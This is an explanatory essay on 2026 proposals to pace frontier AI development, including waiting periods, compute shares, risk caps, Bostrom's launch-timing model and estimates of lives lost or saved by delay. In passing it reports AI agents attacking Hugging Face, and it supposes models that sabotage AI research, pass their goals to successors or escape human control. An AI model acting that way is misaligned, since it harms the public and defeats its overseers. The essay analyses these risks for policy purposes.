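Earlier in 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

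Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He was worried by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
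3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

Earlier that week, OpenAI had said that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same kind of access, in a reply quoted by Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*. He then wrote that pacing is not stopping and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*. Musk also supported the essay, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, more cautiously, but the White House pushed back (Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*).

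On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, and it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

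Two months later, on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit at once. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

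Congress has several AI bills in committee, on subjects from copyright to kill switches, and a new Congress convenes in January. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than Amodei by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)). Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework for frontier AI in the autumn. For now, pacing is voluntary for American companies.

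### What each mechanism limits

Four of the mechanisms below come from the AI Futures Project, which published them the week after the employees' letter. The waiting period comes from Amodei, though it closely resembles the project's nine-month lag.

| Mechanism | What it limits | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All work on making frontier models more capable | That every chip is serving customers or idle |
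| Minimum shares of compute | Chips left over for building better models | What the chips are doing, and the published safety work |
| Nine-month lag | Which models may help with AI research | When each model finished training and what staff use it for |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Using a new model to improve later ones | When the wait began and how staff have used the model since |
| Cap on assessed risk | The danger from a company's work as a whole | Almost everything, including training plans and security |

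The simplest way to enforce a pause is to make companies spend all their compute (chips and computing time) on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could still prepare data for later training and find ways to run models more efficiently, so progress might jump when the pause ended. The AI Futures Project proposed this method in August as a stopgap until the government had something better.

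Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for certain uses would let some training continue. The project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. It would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since it could otherwise use the chips reserved for customers to do some of its research.

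Much safety research also makes models more capable, and an inspector would often be unable to tell it apart from research meant to improve products. The project would therefore make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used those chips to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results. But companies might then keep their best methods out of the safety work, making it less useful. The project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the research turned out well.

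Under the nine-month lag, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would not limit compute. The delay would give people more time to catch a model that would sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The public would also probably get each model before the company could use it to build the next one. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would barely slow research.

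Amodei's waiting period works the same way but is much shorter. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Inspectors would have to judge whether each use counted as AI research, which is hard when the same model writes code for every part of a company.

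*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stricter version that would be easier to check. The company would file a short digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and its staff could use the model only for safety testing until the wait was over. Changing the model would change the fingerprint, so the company couldn't secretly swap in a different model. The company could keep training the model, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular model early, for example to counter one that was already doing damage.

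The cap on assessed risk targets the harm directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming month would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, an average of about 1% a month for each company. That is a substantial risk, because three companies at that level would together have about a 40% chance of causing such a catastrophe within 17 months. The project points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. The 1% comes from an imagined case in which assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if companies race at full speed, and at about 40% if a cap slows them while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers are only illustrative, because the project is highly uncertain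 how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to make safe.

A cap like this would reward companies for choosing safer designs, even slow and expensive ones, and wouldn't hold them back when they had good evidence of safety. But it relies on estimates that nobody can check. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A count of chips leaves much less room for either. Even so, the project thought in August that the cap was probably the ideal system if done well. By December it had concluded that limits shouldn't be based on safety assessments for now, and it preferred limits on compute for AI research. Amodei still favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

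### Why waiting 60 days buys 126

Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use ASI to mean AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost all mental work.

The delay is this short because research continues during the wait with the best model the company is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the last. In 60 days with the old model, they do as much work as they would have done in 30 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. Three such waits set them back 90 days. The total can exceed 60 days only because the company has to wait more than once. If each model were only a little better than the last,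 each wait would delay research much less.

Longer waits delay superintelligence more, but less than proportionally. Each day of a 14-day wait delays it by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by 2.1. Even if the second rate held for longer waits, the extra year Amodei hopes for would require a wait of about 174 days, roughly twice the longest one he proposes as a starting point. The agency in his plan could extend the wait that far, but the 60 days he starts with would add only about a third of a year.

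These figures come from the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, a simulation of how quickly AI will improve as it takes over more of AI research. Lifland (2026) gives the project's own estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
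| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The two sets of results agree well, but both depend on the project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a very wide range. He also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. If AI speeds up research less than the simulation assumes, the waits would cause less delay, but there would also be less acceleration to restrain.

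In the project's model, Anthropic's other measure, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while the company's other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. He considers the 14-day wait more useful, partly because it is practice for longer waits.

### Too weak, about right or unwarranted

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed companies could do so.

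The AI Futures Project disagrees mainly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. He thinks only an international agreement could provide that much time, because America's lead over China is far too short. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. In August the project's members were still divided on whether to start pacing aggressively at once. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also finds the current proposals too weak. The waiting period looks too short even by Amodei's standard, since he asked for at least a year.

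Other critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them severely, but the evaluators at Anthropic aren't backed by any similar threat. He has a point, since Anthropic could drop its 14-day wait at any time, and that wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. When Anthropic called for a pause earlier, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk, for one, would never agree.

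Amodei would answer that this is why he wants a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that the law should leave states free to pass stricter rules and that companies should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the federal rules.

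The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers pacing unwarranted. Its analyst Juan Londono accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and the industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*). Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, so compromise on that point would be difficult. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

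In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Anton Leicht objected instead that nobody has yet defined pacing. Amodei's second essay specifies the length of the wait, but legislators would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable. If they compared each model only with the one before it, a company could improve in many small steps and never have to wait. The LessWrong proposal avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small steps add up.

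## How many lives could a slower AI cost?

If advanced AI would prevent even a small share of the world's deaths, a delay of a few months could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. The shortest waiting period Amodei wants in law, 60 days, might lead to about two million if AI eventually prevented a tenth of all deaths, but nobody knows whether it would. In trials so far, AI has helped far fewer people, mostly through specialised programs that pacing would not affect.

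### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spent much of his career warning that AI might wipe out humanity, makes the most detailed argument that delaying AI causes deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics make. Everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, he argues, so we may live longer by accepting the risk, as a patient with a failing heart might by having a dangerous operation.

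His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

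*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%*

Launching therefore increases the average person's remaining life unless the risk of annihilation is above 97%. Bostrom has told critics that this doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, because the calculation leaves out too much. The 97% figure also depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%.

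### How long would it be worth waiting?

A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 50%, and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so only about 1.25% die because of the wait. Once the risk is down to about 20%, another year lowers it by two points, but about 2% of people die because of the wait, so there is no longer a gain from delaying the launch.

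The table gives the best wait in this model for different starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

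The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. Very fast research is soon finished, and if research achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning without favoring a rush. By that reasoning, someone who put the risk at 75%, as the AI Futures Project did in its illustration, and expected it to fall by a tenth each year should wait about 13 years. That is far longer than any current waiting-period proposal would delay superintelligence.

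Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, because most of the 1,400 years are far away while the danger of dying in the launch is close. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. Where safety research is fast, discounting makes almost no difference. Discounting can shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

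Bostrom also tries a version in which life becomes twice as good and people care more about their next few decades than about distant centuries. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then 8.4 years, when the risk would still be 21%.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year and 5% a year for the next five. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. He therefore advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach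 he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also base the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance.

Whether this is an argument against slowing AI now depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models. Amodei thinks they can learn a lot. If he is right, researchers can already make some of the fast progress Bostrom expects, and it makes sense to slow down earlier than Bostrom recommends. Amodei's waiting period also starts only once a company has a finished model to test, which is close to Bostrom's recommendation, though on a smaller scale.

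### The death rate in Bostrom's model

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, more than three times as high. That rate would mean about 560,000 deaths a day worldwide.

The gap arises because Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Most people have a very low chance of dying for decades and a high one in old age. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years, which are the years that matter when deciding on a short delay.

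The error has a large effect on the answer. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about 11 years. That is a little too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait is still many years. The risk below which he would launch immediately also falls, from about 19% to about 6%, so launching at once is still best if the risk is only 5%. Bostrom warns readers not to take his exact numbers too seriously, but a more realistic death rate can also change the broader conclusion, from launching soon to waiting for years.

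### What 126 days could cost

A simpler estimate doesn't use the 1,400-year figure. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by about 126 days. About 21 million people die worldwide in that time, and the number of lives lost to the delay depends on what share of those deaths AI would have prevented.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 14-day wait (37 days' delay) | 60-day wait (126 days' delay) | One year's delay |
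|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63,000 | about 200,000 | 620,000 |
| 10% | 630,000 | about 2 million | 6.2 million |
| 50% | 3.1 million | about 11 million | 31 million |

Preventing 10% of deaths would save about six million people a year, equivalent to six in ten of the roughly ten million who die of cancer. The people building AI hope for more. If it cured most major diseases, the share of deaths prevented could pass 50%. Amodei, who survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago, shares that hope but still wants to slow AI development.

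A delay of a few months matters even though new medicines take years to test. If a drug needs ten years of trials and chemists discover it 126 days late, patients get it 126 days late. Slow trials postpone the deaths from delay but don't reduce their number. The delay causes fewer deaths only if something other than AI is limiting medical progress. If AI proposed 1,000 promising drugs a year and hospitals could test only 100, there would already be a long queue of untested drugs, and a few months without new candidates would hardly matter.

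The estimate also assumes that progress resumes. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that it might not. It says AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that this momentum would be hard to restart once a pause broke it. People could then lose decades of benefits. The AI researcher Katja Grace considers a very long halt unlikely, arguing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable. A complete stop does risk a long halt, but the risk is much smaller for a 60-day wait during which companies can keep selling their models and doing research with older ones.

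### What AI has saved so far

Few trials of medical AI have been large enough to measure an effect on deaths. In one exception, a trial of nearly 16,000 patients in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues gave some doctors a program that warned them when a patient's heart tracing suggested a high risk of dying. They reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that 3.6% of the patients whose doctors had the program died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. Despite the trial's size, the result was only just statistically significant.

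AI has been tested in larger trials for cancer screening, but there is no evidence yet on whether it reduces deaths. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers while doing 44% less reading. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have become dangerous, so a better measure is how many women developed cancer between screenings. In results published in January 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women did so with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the AI was not missing dangerous tumours.

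In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant. Reviewers judged clinicians with the assistant to have made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards.

The evidence on AI-designed drugs is thinner. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the drug. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out, on average, 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is too short to tell whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

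All this is a weak guide to what superintelligence could do, just as the first few thousand miles of self-driving were a weak guide to Waymo's later safety record. But most of these benefits came from specialised programs for reading scans and heart tracings or designing molecules, which limits on frontier models wouldn't have affected. The Nairobi clinics used a general model, but one that OpenAI already sold.

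### What would still take time

Rentosertib also shows that testing a drug can take longer than designing it. Insilico needed about 18 months to get from choosing a protein to having a drug ready for final laboratory tests. It then took about three years of testing in people to reach the small trial described above, and larger trials normally follow. AI can help to choose patients and analyse results, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for five years.

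After a drug is approved, factories have to make it, doctors have to learn to use it and someone has to pay for it. More than a million people a year still die of tuberculosis, although drugs that cure most cases have existed for decades. Better AI might help health services find and treat these patients, but a lack of scientific knowledge is not the main cause of these deaths.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how soon its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Medicine is a hard case for both reasons. Confirming that a treatment works requires following patients'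 health for months or years, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof.

If they are right, a short delay at the frontier would cause far fewer deaths than the table suggests, because hospitals and regulators would still be catching up with earlier models. If superintelligence could remove those obstacles too, for example by predicting side effects well enough to make trials much shorter, the table would be closer to the truth. Bostrom expects clinical trials to keep AI that falls just short of superintelligence from lowering death rates quickly, but in his model death rates drop as soon as superintelligence arrives.

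Most pacing proposals would also let doctors and scientists keep using existing models, so the lives at stake are those that only later models could save. A drug company could use a new model even during Amodei's waiting period. Under the AI Futures Project's plan to reserve at least 70% of compute for customers, medical researchers might get more computing time than they do now.

Medical progress from today's models would also mean that fewer people die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that, within five years, treatments would slow age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could still expect to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one reader of the paper called a glaring omission.

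### People not yet born

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, not future generations, so if everyone died, the loss in his model would be about eight billion lives. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. It implies that, other things being equal, we are permitted but not obliged to create people who would have good lives. The view is controversial, and Elliott (2024) argues against every version of it in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*.

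Even a little concern for future people changes the results. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live another 1,008 years, instead of 1,120.

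Bostrom replied to critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it should carry some weight. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. They do, but that doesn't mean those citizens are indifferent to extinction. Many parents and grandparents would refuse a longer life for themselves if it put their family's future at serious risk.

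Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also objects to how large a risk Bostrom's simplest timing model allows. In that model, if safety research is making no progress, launching immediately is the best choice even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Häggström thinks most people would find such a gamble absurd, and that a calculation based on length and quality of life ignores what they want. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence.

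The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a surgeon asks the patient first and only one person dies if the operation goes wrong. A few companies building superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including people who had refused. People also have very different amounts to lose. An 80-year-old with heart disease might reasonably accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy ten-year-old could wait 20 years and probably still benefit. Bostrom accepts that the old and ill should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour going faster, but that would expose healthy children to a risk they don't need to take.

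### Does slowing research harm patients?

Some people who favour faster AI argue that if a government forces companies to slow down, it harms the patients who die waiting for a cure, much as a gunman would harm a patient by stopping a surgeon from operating. Their opponents reply that the disease kills these patients. Nobody accuses a scientist of harming people by retiring a year before making a discovery, or a government of doing so by rejecting a grant application.

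A pacing law falls between these cases. Unlike the scientist who retires, the government would be using force to stop work that others want to do. But the gunman keeps a particular patient from a treatment that exists. With a pacing law, the cure might never have come anyway, and nobody could say whom it would have saved.

The distinction between a harm and a lost benefit matters for blame, but it helps the case for speed less than its supporters think. If forcing someone to bear a deadly risk is worse than failing to save them, that counts against a company that launches a dangerous model as well as against a government that delays a safe one. The distinction also doesn't change the count of net lives saved, since a patient who dies because a cure came 126 days late belongs in the total either way.

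## How many lives could a slower AI save?

If AI might kill everyone, a delay has to lower that risk only slightly to save lives on net. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of those deaths. During a year's delay, 31 million people would then die whom AI would have saved, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. The delay would still save lives on net if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold falls to about 0.08 points.

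It is much harder to know whether a delay would lower the risk, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research makes AI safer.

### The break-even sum

The sum counts only people who are alive now:

*Reduction in risk needed = deaths caused by the delay ÷ number of people alive*

The table gives the reduction needed, in percentage points, for a year's delay and for the delays that 14-day and 60-day waiting periods might cause.

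| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 37 days (14-day wait) | 126 days (60-day wait) | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The sum leaves out some considerations that favour delay. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should accept a longer delay, as in Bostrom's model. Most people who die in a given year are old, while a catastrophe would kill children too, so counting life-years instead of lives would favour delay if AI added only a few years to each life it saved. This age difference would matter less if AI cured ageing, because an 85-year-old who just missed the cure would also lose centuries.

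Other omitted factors favour speed. A delay prolongs illness and poverty that AI might relieve, and these harms don't appear in a count of deaths. A catastrophe might also kill far fewer people. If it killed one person in ten, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about four percentage points instead of 0.4.

The sum also assumes that the delay removes some of the risk for good. If a company launched an equally dangerous system a year later, the delay would give the victims one more year of life but wouldn't save them. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, someone who puts the whole risk below 0.4% should reject a year's delay, because even removing the risk completely would save fewer people than would die because of the delay.

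### Why extra time can add danger

Economists who study the pace of AI distinguish two kinds of danger, following Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of spending time with a model of a given capability. It grows with time because the longer people run a model that might act against their intentions, the more chances it has to do so. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes.

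Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose a company will build five more models, each new model brings a 2% chance of catastrophe, and each month with the current one brings 0.2%. (Simply adding these up slightly overstates the total.)

| Pace | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model every 3 months | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| A new model every 6 months | 6% | 10% | 16% |
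| Every 6 months, with safety research that cuts both hazards by 40% | 3.6% | 6% | 9.6% |

Developing AI at half the speed raises the risk from 13% to 16% if nobody learns anything about safety. The slower pace lowers the risk only if safety research cuts both hazards by more than about a fifth, because it has to make up for the extra months.

State hazard probably rises as models get stronger. A month spent with a model that is almost able to escape human control then adds far more danger than a month spent with a fairly weak one.

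### A year of safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both hazards in a model of an AI company. The company divides its compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, and each improvement in its models speeds up research on the next.

The model begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI beats the top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half the compute going to research on stronger AI and 5% to safety research. The chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, is 75%. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when AI is strongest and improving fastest.

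The regulator promises to keep the risk in any month under a ceiling, which comes to about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

These promises can conflict. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the company's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, but the company also has to build the stronger models in that time. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

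Gan proposes that the company spend a year putting all its compute into safety research before starting its original schedule. Its compute will have quadrupled by then, so the schedule will take an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. If it is as productive as assumed, the chance falls to 2%.

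Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is this small only because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end. A hospital that relied on the company's models would have to do without them for those 30 months, and patients could die as a result.

A version that loses less value starts with 7.5 months of only safety research and then gives customers 39% of the compute. It loses 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of the value in the first two. It also leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, though only if safety research is as productive as assumed.

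### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75%, the year's lead and the effect of safety research are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, which proposed the ceiling. In the project's example, a cap on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research, at the usual 5% of compute, would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured the true figure, and Gan presents the results as consequences of the project's judgments, not as estimates.

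The comparison between rules is more useful than the 8%. Gan sets each rule below to delay progress by up to a year, except the one that causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 |
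| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| More compute for safety at customers' expense, no delay | −29.1 | −7.4 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Only older models may help with AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 |

How the company uses its compute matters more than the delay. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with no delay, does more good than a year's pause in which all the compute serves customers. A ceiling can backfire when safety research is weak, because the company stays under it by going slowly and spends many more months with dangerous models. Gan's company follows the ceiling in a simple way, and a better plan might do less harm.

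The last rule also slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. Gan needs a 21-month lag for a year's delay when safety research is as productive as assumed, and Amodei's similar waiting period is far shorter than that.

If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, and the lag would raise it by 16.8. A year's pause at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later gets through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that making the same amount of progress faster is no more dangerous. Many people who worry about AI believe it is more dangerous, and if they are right, a burst of progress after a pause could make things worse.

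Bostrom recommends pausing late, when researchers can study a nearly finished superintelligence. In Gan's main scenario, an immediate pause is best because what researchers learn early protects people from every later model. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models change, it is best to wait about nine months before pausing, but this lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing immediately.

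Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let companies respond to one another. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate whatever the companies do, and disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of safety, so slowing down reduces the danger. But companies that care only about profit may race anyway, even if safety improves almost as fast as they can develop AI and a slight slowdown would keep AI from getting ahead.

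### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who can change the rule as evidence arrives. In the model, people can learn by doing, which means developing or using more of the technology, but nobody can reverse the expansion if it turns out to be harmful. They can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear, but waiting delays the benefits. Going slowly now therefore has an option value, because the regulator can still allow faster expansion later if the evidence is good.

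The company in the model may know more than the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks. It gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far a company may expand by each date. The regulator uses everything it knows so far to set the cap at the point where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. For example, it might allow a company to run 1,000 AI agents in January and 10,000 in June, provided the first 1,000 cause no trouble. The company pays nothing to expand up to the cap and can't pay to go beyond it.

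Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. They prove in their first theorem that no rule, including any tax, can guarantee society a better worst-case result than a cap. If the company has no private information, the regulator does as well with the cap as it would by running the technology itself. A company that knows more may choose to stay below the cap. Since it is more eager to expand than society is, any reason good enough to make it hold back is also good enough for society.

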